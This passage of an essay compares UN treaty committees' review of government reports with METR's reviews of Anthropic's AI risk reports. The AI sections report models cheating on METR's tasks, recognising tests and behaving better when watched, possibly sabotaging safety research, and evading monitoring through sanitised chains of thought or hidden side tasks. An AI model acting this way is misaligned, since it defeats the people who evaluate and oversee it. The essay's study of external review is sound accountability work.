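Counts of reprisals can also miss successful intimidation, because a government that frightens every potential witness into silence may have no new cases against it. In a third of the countries in the Secretary-General's 2022 report, people had stayed away from the UN or agreed to report only anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to Global Issues' *Human rights* (2022).

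Reprisals make honesty less attractive because they lower the chance of exposure. The factory in the earlier example admitted its spills only because residents were testing the river. If it could scare the residents away, it would do better to hide its spills again. Cross-border reprisals are especially damaging because exiles and foreign organisations may be the only critics left when local groups are too afraid to speak.

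### When the outsiders are wrong

Governments and their supporters often answer counter-reports by calling them false. Mao Junxiang, who directs a human rights research centre at a Chinese university, attended the 2024 review and accused foreign NGOs of submitting "false and defamatory materials" about China. Nobody can check an accusation this general. A critic who wants to correct an NGO's report has to identify the false claim and produce evidence against it.

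Politics can take the place of such an argument, as it did in the dispute over Xinjiang, the region where China detained large numbers of Uyghurs. In 2022 nearly 1,000 organisations, including 20 Chinese NGOs with consultative status, urged the UN's human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, not to release her office's assessment, which they called "full of lies". Her office published it minutes before her term ended, and concluded that China's actions could amount to crimes against humanity. China's president, Xi Jinping, then called several heads of state to ask for their support, and the Human Rights Council voted against debating the assessment by a margin of two. At China's review in 2024, the United States condemned "the ongoing genocide" in Xinjiang, while Russia, Iran and Venezuela praised China's achievements, but each country had only 45 seconds to speak, which was too short to go through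 the evidence.

Independent NGOs have reasons to exaggerate. An organisation that relies on donations may gain from dramatic cases and from work on countries already in the news. But it also needs a reputation for accuracy, which a single exposed falsehood could damage. Terman and Voeten cite an article by Hill, Moore and Mukherjee on bias in Amnesty International's reports as part of the evidence that who gets criticised depends on more than actual violations. Such selectivity can mislead readers even if every report is true, because a country that attracts more reports may look worse than one with more serious abuses.

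Agreement between NGOs helps only if they gathered their evidence separately. Suppose two NGOs each get the facts of alleged beatings wrong in one case in ten. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about one case in a hundred. If they rely on the same witnesses, they may make the same mistakes, and both could still be wrong in one case in ten.

Reprisals make this kind of checking harder. NGOs often have to conceal witnesses' names to protect them, so a committee may be unable to tell whether two reports rely on the same witness. Even an honest government may struggle to investigate a complaint if it does not know who was beaten, where or when. Someone both sides trust could examine the evidence in private and publish only a judgement on whether it supports the complaint. The UN already does part of this when it verifies claims of reprisals without publishing them, to keep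 the victims safe.

Governments can also let independent investigators in. China has restricted UN experts' access to the country, which makes it harder to verify the claims it disputes.

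## Treaty committees without reports, time or money

A review can also fail even when nobody lies, bribes an auditor or threatens a witness. Some governments never send a report. Others send one but wait so long for the review that the report is out of date when the committee discusses it.

### Governments that send nothing

According to the United Nations' *Compliance by States parties with their reporting obligations* (2018), 27 of the 162 parties to the torture convention owed the committee a first report at the end of 2017, and 16 of those reports were more than ten years late. Another 46 were late with one of the periodic reports that follow the first. Only 34 of 197 states were up to date under every treaty they had joined.

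By 1 May 2026 the convention had 176 parties. According to UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Concludes Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), 25 of them owed a first report and 40 a periodic one, so the share of parties behind on their reports had fallen from 45 to 37 percent. The number of overdue reports also fell under two other treaties, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026) and *Beyond the UN's walls* (2026) by IWRAW Asia Pacific, which helps women's groups take part in reviews.

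| Treaty | Overdue at the end of 2017 | Overdue more recently |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 27 first, 46 periodic | 25 first, 40 periodic (May 2026) |
| Economic and social rights | 27 first, 42 periodic | 21 first, 28 periodic (February 2026) |
| Women | 4 first, 45 periodic | 10 periodic (May 2025) |

The improvement may be partly due to how overdue reports are counted. The 2017 count used the original deadlines, but governments that choose the simplified procedure get new ones. Meanwhile, the number of reports governments send has dropped sharply since 2019. UN officials showed the figures to the committees' chairs in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), an automatically generated transcript. The chair of the women's committee, Nahla Haidar, attributed some of the drop to the pandemic.

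A government that doesn't report may be short of staff rather than hiding something. A state that has joined the seven most widely ratified treaties owes roughly eight reports every five years, if it reports on four of them every four years and on the other three every five. That is a heavy load for a small civil service. In 2017, Belize, Grenada, Lesotho and San Marino were among the countries with eight or nine overdue reports. The UN has a programme to help officials with this work, but in 2025 it received as little as 13 percent of its budget.

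Whatever the reason, a government that submits no report makes no claims for an NGO to contradict. It may also avoid review altogether, and without a review, an NGO has no occasion to submit a shadow report to the committee.

### Reviewing a government without its report

When a government doesn't submit a report, a committee can review the government anyway. It sets a date, draws up questions from what NGOs, national institutions and other UN bodies have told it, and publishes its conclusions whether or not the government sends a delegation. This gives the government a reason to write something, because otherwise the committee will hear only from the government's critics.

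Committees rarely review a government that hasn't submitted a report. According to the United Nations transcript, they did so only once in 2024 and 2025 combined. Such a review leaves a committee less time for the governments that did report. In January 2026 the committees already had 332 reports waiting to be examined, according to ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026).

The racial discrimination committee instead now rewards late governments for reporting by offering the simplified procedure, which many governments prefer, only to those whose reports are long overdue. UN officials told the chairs that governments that report on time feel penalised, and this complaint has some merit.

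### What a long wait does to a report

The torture committee received 11 reports in the year to May 2026 and reviewed eight governments, which left 52 reports waiting. At that rate, it would need six and a half years to clear them, even if no more arrived. UN officials have made estimates for all the committees, assuming two sessions a year, and the slowest two would need five years.

The torture committee can't keep up with the reports it receives, and the wait would be far longer if every government reported on time. The torture convention requires a report every four years, so its 176 parties should send about 44 a year, four times as many as the committee received.

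Suppose the imaginary government reports in 2026 that 61 percent of detainees see a doctor within a day, and the committee reviews the report in 2031. By then the figure may be badly wrong, even if it was correct when officials wrote it. When there is a long delay, the racial discrimination committee sends the government a short list of new concerns, many of them from NGOs, and asks it to bring answers to the meeting. But if the government gives its answers only at the meeting, outsiders have no time to check them.

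The lawyers' association has to update its report too, by finding out whether prosecutors ever investigated the forty complaints and adding whatever has happened since. IWRAW Asia Pacific points out that when a review is late, NGOs have to cover more than the usual four years of laws and policies. A ministry has permanent staff for such work, while a small NGO may have lost the grant that funded the first version or the employee who wrote it.

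Delay also weakens the fear of exposure. A minister who approves a misleading report in 2026 may have left office by the time it is exposed in 2031, leaving a successor to face the embarrassment.

The shortage of time and the shortage of reports make each other worse. The UN allots meeting time to each committee according to how many reports it received in the previous four years, so fewer reports mean less time. A government that expects to wait four or five years for its review has little reason to hurry with the next report.

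### The funding crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN depends on its members' annual contributions, but many governments pay late, and its cash reserves are too small to cover the gap. Two countries must contribute 42 percent of the regular budget, so the UN may run short even if every other country pays on time.

In June 2025, ISHR reported that six committees each had to cancel one of their three sessions that year, which postponed at least 35 reviews. By December the number had reached 39. The torture committee and the Human Rights Committee had never before lost a session for lack of money. Preeti Saran, chair of the economic and social rights committee, put the loss of meeting time in 2025 at over 30 percent. UN officials later put it at 40 percent for 2025 and 43 percent for 2026, though they may have measured it differently.

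Reviews seem to have fallen from 145 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. ISHR calls these sessions, but ten committees that meet two or three times a year could not hold that many, so the figures are almost certainly for reviews. UN officials expected about 86 reviews in 2026.

The committees began 2026 with shorter sessions. The economic and social rights committee met for 2.6 weeks instead of four, according to OHCHR's *HRTB Weekly Update 1* (2026). The women's committee lost its summer session. In May the torture committee still did not know whether it would meet again that year. The UN also cut 18 (16 percent) of the posts that support the committees, according to ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other NGOs.

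Some committees were meeting again by the autumn. Leiden Law Blog's *The Committee on the Rights of the Child 101* (2026) says the children's committee was due to begin a five-week stay in Geneva on 1 September. A week later, the disability committee published its findings on five countries (Scoop, 2026). These sessions slow the growth of the backlog but do not make up for the time already lost.

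The governments under review also fund the committees that review them, so they can weaken a committee by withholding money, without trying to influence its conclusions. In Gujarat, by contrast, factories could keep a lenient auditor by paying for another audit. *At a Crossroads*, written by NGOs, blames political pressure from states that do not want the UN's budget to grow. Leiden Law Blog likewise argues that governments are unwilling to pay for scrutiny they claim to welcome. But the cash shortage hit other parts of the UN too, so the cancelled sessions do not show that governments set out to weaken these committees.

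### Fewer chances for outsiders to speak

The cuts fell heavily on NGOs. Since January 2024 the UN has provided online access to the committees' formal meetings only for discussions with governments. Officials can therefore answer questions from their own capital, but NGOs must travel to Geneva to brief a committee formally. Some committees arrange informal video calls with NGOs instead.

The number of organisations that briefed the torture committee in private fell from 111 in 2023 to 65 in 2025. At the Human Rights Committee, participation fell from 220 to 94 in a single year. Some of this drop reflects fewer reviews, but late decisions made it worse. In June 2025 the UN confirmed a session of the women's committee less than a month before it began, and almost a week after the deadline for shadow reports. NGOs had to write their reports without knowing whether anyone would use them, then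 get visas and flights in about three weeks. IWRAW Asia Pacific says far fewer came than usual.

Written submissions increased over the same period, so a count of shadow reports alone would suggest that outside scrutiny was growing. Haidar told the other chairs that written submissions are a poor substitute for confidential meetings, because people who fear reprisals will say more in private than they will write down. The women's committee used to hear from them before it drew up its questions to a government. Without those meetings, Haidar said, the questions are dull and poorly targeted, and governments give dull replies. Under the simplified procedure those replies are the government's report, so losing the meetings can also make the self-report less informative.

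### Reports as a ritual

Ritual compliance means doing what a procedure requires while ignoring its purpose. A government can file its report on time and send a delegation to the committee without changing anything. At the end of 2017, the states with no overdue reports included Norway and New Zealand, but also China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan. France, Japan and the United States each had a report overdue. Reporting on time is evidently a poor guide to how a government treats people or how much it admits.

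Having to write so many reports encourages officials to treat them as a formality. When officials face one deadline after another and expect no one to read a report for years, they may well copy the last one and update the dates.

Follow-up is supposed to prevent this. After each review, the economic and social rights committee picks three urgent recommendations for the government to act on within 24 months and then report back on. In February 2026, 18 of these reports were overdue, and the members responsible could examine only two per session, so meeting the deadline would not have guaranteed a quick review.

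The torture committee received follow-up reports from 14 governments in the year to May 2026 and was still sending reminders to many others. Outsiders had sent it accounts of only two governments' replies, Thailand's and Türkiye's (UN Geneva, 2026). NGOs put most of their effort into the main review, so a government can describe what it did afterwards with little risk of being contradicted.

The committee members who read all this are unpaid. When the economic and social rights committee lost its preparatory week, Saran said, members worked from 8 a.m. until about 8 p.m., through lunch. Committees also moved work online between sessions. The racial discrimination committee's representative objected that members do this work on their employers' time, so the employers are in effect subsidising the UN, and that members in distant time zones have to join calls in the middle of the night.

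Unpaid work on this scale favours people who are retired, have a flexible university post or draw a government salary. Some members do work for a government, and although they may be fair, their income comes from the kind of institution the committee reviews.

### Two reforms that ran out of money

The simplified procedure was meant to produce more and better reports, and the chairs agreed to make it the standard method. It has worked well for the torture committee, which introduced it. Members comment on draft questions online and approve them quickly in session, and the committee's representative told the other chairs that discussions with governments had become more focused and practical.

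Elsewhere the procedure is breaking down. It shifts work from governments to the committee, whose staff must research the country without a new government report to start from before they can ask good questions. The economic and social rights committee spent several sessions preparing to adopt the procedure, then learned there was no money for it. The Human Rights Committee still offers it, but governments miss the one-year deadline for their answers.

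The racial discrimination committee's representative wanted to drop the procedure, arguing that "you scrap policies that do not work". Each set of concluding observations already specifies what the government's next report should cover and when it is due, so a second list is unnecessary. This argument is reasonable if the review follows soon afterwards. But after five years, the old conclusions will not mention the newest abuses, and a government can leave those out of its report and still answer every question it was asked.

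The other reform was a fixed calendar under which each committee would review every government once in eight years. Governments could no longer avoid review by not sending a report, and NGOs would know years ahead when to prepare. But the torture committee would have to review 22 governments a year to cover all 176 parties to its treaty in eight years. At its recent pace of eight a year, a full round would take 22 years. UN officials estimate that a full round would take the committees about 18 years on average, up from 12 in a similar calculation a year earlier.

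Newer proposals include joint reviews by several committees, reviews held outside Geneva, and an online system through which governments would submit their reports. TB-Net's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), a statement by a network of NGOs and its partners, supports the online system provided that everyone can see each change a government makes and outsiders have enough time to respond. Without these safeguards, a government could quietly replace a claim as soon as an NGO had disproved it.

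### Four years against a few weeks

Even a treaty committee with enough money would review a government only every four years or so. Police practices often change slowly enough for the committee's findings to remain useful, but AI companies now release new models every few weeks. A company that released one every two months would publish 24 system cards between reviews, and by the next review its customers would have stopped using most of the models those cards described.

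Even a review that took four months could arrive after the company had replaced the model. It might still improve later system cards if the company reused the same tests and safeguards. But to affect whether the company releases a particular model, reviewers would have to start before the release, with staff, funding and access already arranged.

Reviewers who could not keep up with every release could choose some at random. A company would then have to prepare each system card as if someone might check it within weeks, unlike a government that knows a treaty committee will not review its report for five years.

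## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest series of paired reports in AI. Unlike a government under treaty review, Anthropic invites METR to review its reports and shows it documents the public cannot read.

METR completed five rounds of review between October 2025 and November 2026. In each round it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. It also found an inaccurate statement about a staff survey and several arguments too weak to support their conclusions. Anthropic corrected some facts and strengthened some arguments in response, but METR recorded no case in which its criticism changed Anthropic's conclusion about the overall risk.

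### The pilot of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might quietly spoil research meant to make its successors safe, for example. Anthropic put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". It wrote the report as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy, and published it with an internal review and one by METR.

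METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of exchanges with Anthropic. The company gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of its test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how capable its Claude Opus 4 model was. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests. METR could not publish the answers, so it tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

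Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its model to make its chain of thought look acceptable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it replies, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write innocent reasoning and behave as before, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model will do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

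Fear of exposure is unlikely to explain this correction, because METR had no training records of its own and could not have proved the first answer wrong. METR asked a specific question, and someone at Anthropic checked. The treaty committees' lists of issues work similarly, though they depend on the government being willing to check.

METR sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to affect the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not change the main conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. An earlier draft of the pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, so the published version listed nine minor and three significant issues, including a few new ones. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal bad intentions, since a model might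 learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to redact, which covered technical details of training and internal research. METR judged the redactions reasonable but recommended a public summary of the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the extra computing effort behind Opus 4. It did not publish the figure, which METR could not verify directly.

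### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed it twice. The first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version of 11 February. Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of that review, and METR then wrote a second review, with the same title, of the version of 3 March. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections are missing from the second.

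| Point in Anthropic's report | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals | Significant issue; mostly agree | Sufficient; agree |
| What abilities a model would need for sabotage | Significant issue: state them clearly enough to test | Issue removed |
| A test that Anthropic called unreliable without giving the result | Anthropic gave the result privately | Removed, because Anthropic added information to its report |
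| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment | Significant issues; uncertain | No change |
| None of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher | Minor issue: somewhat overstated | No change |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | No change |

The first row shows the largest improvement. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR objected that earlier stages could produce such goals too, and dropped the objection in March. In all, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. Its list of removed issues gives the passages it had objected to, but not the text that replaced them. A company can resolve an objection by supplying the missing argument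 or by deleting the sentence, and deleting it would leave readers with less to check.

METR's two main objections still applied after the revision. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR had also seen the model cheat on some of METR's own tasks, which suggested that Anthropic's assessment could have missed other bad behaviour. The second was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own, and most of that evidence came from a small staff survey.

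For this round, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought the redactions were generally reasonable, although it would have released some information from one and changed the label on another. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

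METR expected Anthropic to publish a version resembling the March document, but advised readers to use its February review because that review covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, because if only the later review were public, readers would see a fairly sound risk report without knowing how much of its soundness came from outside review.

### A survey of sixteen employees

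The next round centred on the same survey. In a section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development (R&D) was very low. Most of its tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

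METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* draws on the staff survey's questions, which Anthropic shared privately. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. According to the survey's title and opening line, staff answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level under company policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

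Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other 11, to clarify what they meant. If any of the 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, the survey would not have shown it. METR saw no sign that anyone had pressed the five hard to change their minds, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It then wrote to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had "clearly" been answering a different question. METR replied that the sentence was still inaccurate. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50 percent, and one had given no direct answer.

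METR had made the same mistake in both of its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, writing that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It had evidently relied on Anthropic's account of the follow-up, and found the error only after asking about the survey again for a different review. A counter-report that relies on a developer's own summaries can repeat their errors and, because it comes from an outsider, make them more credible.

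METR gave Anthropic two versions of this review on 27 April 2026 and published both in May. The original covers the risk report as it stood, and the updated version accounts for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

| Subject | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the participants" | Significant issue: counts a missing answer as a negative one | Removed, because METR expects Anthropic to mention the missing answer |
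| The risk report leaves out the word "modest" when it describes the improvements to software and tools | Minor issue: slightly overstates the result | Removed, because METR expects Anthropic to add the word |
| Presentation of the evidence overall | One significant issue | No issues |
| The survey's value as evidence | Little | Little |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Agree, but the evidence is inadequate | Agree, but the evidence is inadequate |

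In the updated review, METR credits Anthropic for corrections that Anthropic had not yet published. METR disclosed this and advised readers to use the original. The two reviews show that METR's questions brought out a fact missing from the self-report, and that METR made it public whether or not Anthropic amended the report. They do not show that Anthropic did amend it. The pilot and the March revision are stronger evidence that Anthropic made changes, because METR saw the changed documents.

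Correcting "none of 16" to "none of the 15 who answered" would hardly change anyone's view of the danger. The survey's design mattered far more, and rewording the report could not fix it after the staff had answered. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral questions and an answer option for people who thought the chance was below 1 percent.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

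METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated R&D if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. It agreed because it had since tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that the risk was low for the time being because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D. METR agreed that the model was not close to full automation, but was "uncertain" whether this was enough to consider the risk low. A model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress enormously, and so create the dangers that Anthropic had linked to full automation.

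An invented example shows how a weak argument can come with a sound conclusion. Suppose that a reviewer begins by thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it lacks the ability, a staff survey will be reassuring 95 percent of the time. If it has the ability, the survey will still be reassuring 80 percent of the time, because the questions lean that way and the staff may misjudge the model. After a reassuring survey, the chance that the model has the ability is

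(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086,

or nearly 9 percent. The survey has barely helped. The model then spends months in public use and nobody sees the ability. Say that this would happen 98 percent of the time if the model lacked it, but only 10 percent of the time if the model had it. The chance falls to just under 1 percent. The company's conclusion is now well supported, but almost none of the support comes from the survey it cited.

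The distinction matters most when a company is deciding whether to release its next model. The company does not yet have months of harmless public use to cite, so it has only the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate. A reader who sees only the word "agree" in a summary table will miss this.

### The August 2026 report

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's next risk report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, not to a review. METR's involvement did help complete the list of incidents, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

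METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

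This kind of agreement does not last long. If a model seems safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason weakens with each more capable model, even if the developer's safeguards remain equally good.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues made small wording changes and improved a point of method, but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic had published its own report two months earlier, so the criticism could only influence a later one.

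Some of METR's criticisms recur. It raised the problem of models recognising tests in October 2025 and again in both reviews of the Opus 4.6 report. By August 2026, the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed, under limitations, the possibility that this awareness was more common than the company believed. The disclosure is candid, but it does not remove the weakness. The same page lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In May, METR had asked Anthropic to consider how much AI was speeding up research short of full automation, and in August the company was measuring whether the pace of progress had doubled. METR may have prompted this change, or Anthropic may have wanted a better measure anyway.

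### Just under two, or about two

The doubling was the subject of the fifth round, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR had much more access this time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

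In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two, the level at which the company thought the speed-up might start to become dangerous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

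The public sentence was true, since the central estimate was below two. But readers could reasonably have concluded from it that Anthropic had not reached its own warning level, when the company privately thought it might have. The public report did caution that Anthropic was "less confident" in this assessment, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, but this was vaguer than the sentence it replaced.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's own measurements did not settle whether they had. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses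 gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. These figures are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a report that places the company on one side of the threshold claims more than the data support.

This is the strongest evidence in the series that a reader with access to unpublished material can improve the public record. An outsider with only the published report could not have known that a less reassuring sentence existed.

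### What readers of the public version could not see

The public learned less from the November work than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

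Anthropic's reason is plausible. If the company has found ways to make AI research faster, publishing them could help its rivals and bring the danger closer. The redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. Other experts might therefore have reached a different view, but they can't see the evidence.

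Anthropic had withheld less in earlier rounds, but what it withheld could still change a careful reader's view of the report. In the October round, examples withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In the Opus 4.6 round, Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model's true performance was probably worse than Anthropic had reported.

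That error made the model look more dangerous than it was, so it can't have been meant to reassure anyone. It still worried METR slightly, because one flawed experiment made it more likely that others in the report had undetected flaws. METR mentioned the error in its review, as it did the missing survey answer. Its reviews partly serve to publish facts that the company has disclosed privately.

METR did not review the February 2026 Risk Report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Nobody outside the company asked about those sections in this process, so they may contain errors like the one about the survey. Checking reviewed and unreviewed sections against internal records and comparing their accuracy would be a much better test of whether METR's reviews make Anthropic's reports more accurate. Anthropic knew while writing that METR would read certain sections and may have written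 those more carefully from the start, an effect that this comparison would also detect but before-and-after comparisons miss.

### Who invites, pays and edits the reviewer

Anthropic's power over METR's text has varied, and so has its use of that power.

| Review published | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one staff interview | Review before publication, meant to protect confidential information | No changes |
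| March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some monitoring results | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

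A review may have no redactions because its reviewers saw little confidential material. The October 2026 review had none, but its reviewers had read only one document. In November, METR knew far more but could show readers less of the basis for its conclusions.

A veto can do harm even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a sentence to avoid provoking one. Nobody outside METR could detect this. Two safeguards limited the danger in the earlier rounds of 2026. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions, and Anthropic let it tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication. METR said in March and May that it wanted to stop giving companies general vetoes and let them remove only sensitive information, and its November redaction statements don't mention a veto.

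Anthropic did not pay METR for the November work, but it supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell use of their models). Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. It also receives access and tokens from several AI companies and uses them for its other research and engineering, so a dispute with Anthropic could affect more of METR's work than one review.

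Anthropic doesn't pay METR but does decide whether to let it in, so METR has only one of the two protections that auditors had under the new system in Gujarat. The Gujarat experiment didn't test the two separately, so we can't infer from it how an unpaid but invited reviewer will behave. METR's published criticism is some evidence of independence. METR called the support for one conclusion inadequate and the support for another far from adequate, and Anthropic let both judgements stand.

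Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

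The essay was a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so at once and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is too generous to the proposal, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But Gyges's argument is stronger against METR as an enforcer than against METR as a source of information. METR could not have forced Anthropic to change the sentence about the survey, but it found and published the error.

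Someone other than Anthropic's management could order a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report and had not done so. He says the trust should at least request one next time. A reviewer who answered to the trust would depend less on management's goodwill, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's structure.

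### One review of four companies

METR has also tried assessing risk without starting from a company's report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company would operate outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March.

The companies let METR test internal models, read those models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence about how staff controlled their AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over that report. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the companies had withheld anything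 important to its conclusions.

When METR reviews a risk report, the company chooses the claims and METR judges how well the evidence supports them, so the review can easily miss a danger the company never wrote about. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR chose the question and put it to all four companies for the same period, so no company could avoid it by leaving it out of its own report. The companies also had less reason to fear that admitting a weakness would make them look worse than rivals who hadn't disclosed theirs.

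A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher found weaknesses that questions about a written report could not have revealed, but METR judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current models would find them very hard to exploit.

A joint assessment can tell the public more about the danger, but it leaves no self-report to compare with METR's account, and so no company statement to correct. The missing survey answer came to light because Anthropic had made a precise statement and METR asked what it was based on. Joint assessments also cover only developers who agree to take part, and a company with something serious to hide has the most reason to decline.

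## Public scorecards and independent retests

Even if a company turns away reviewers such as METR, outsiders can grade what it publishes and test its public models. Scorecards compare companies by their documents and known conduct, and may embarrass those that publish little. A retest repeats a company's measurement, so it can show that a published figure is wrong.

### How the AI Safety Index works

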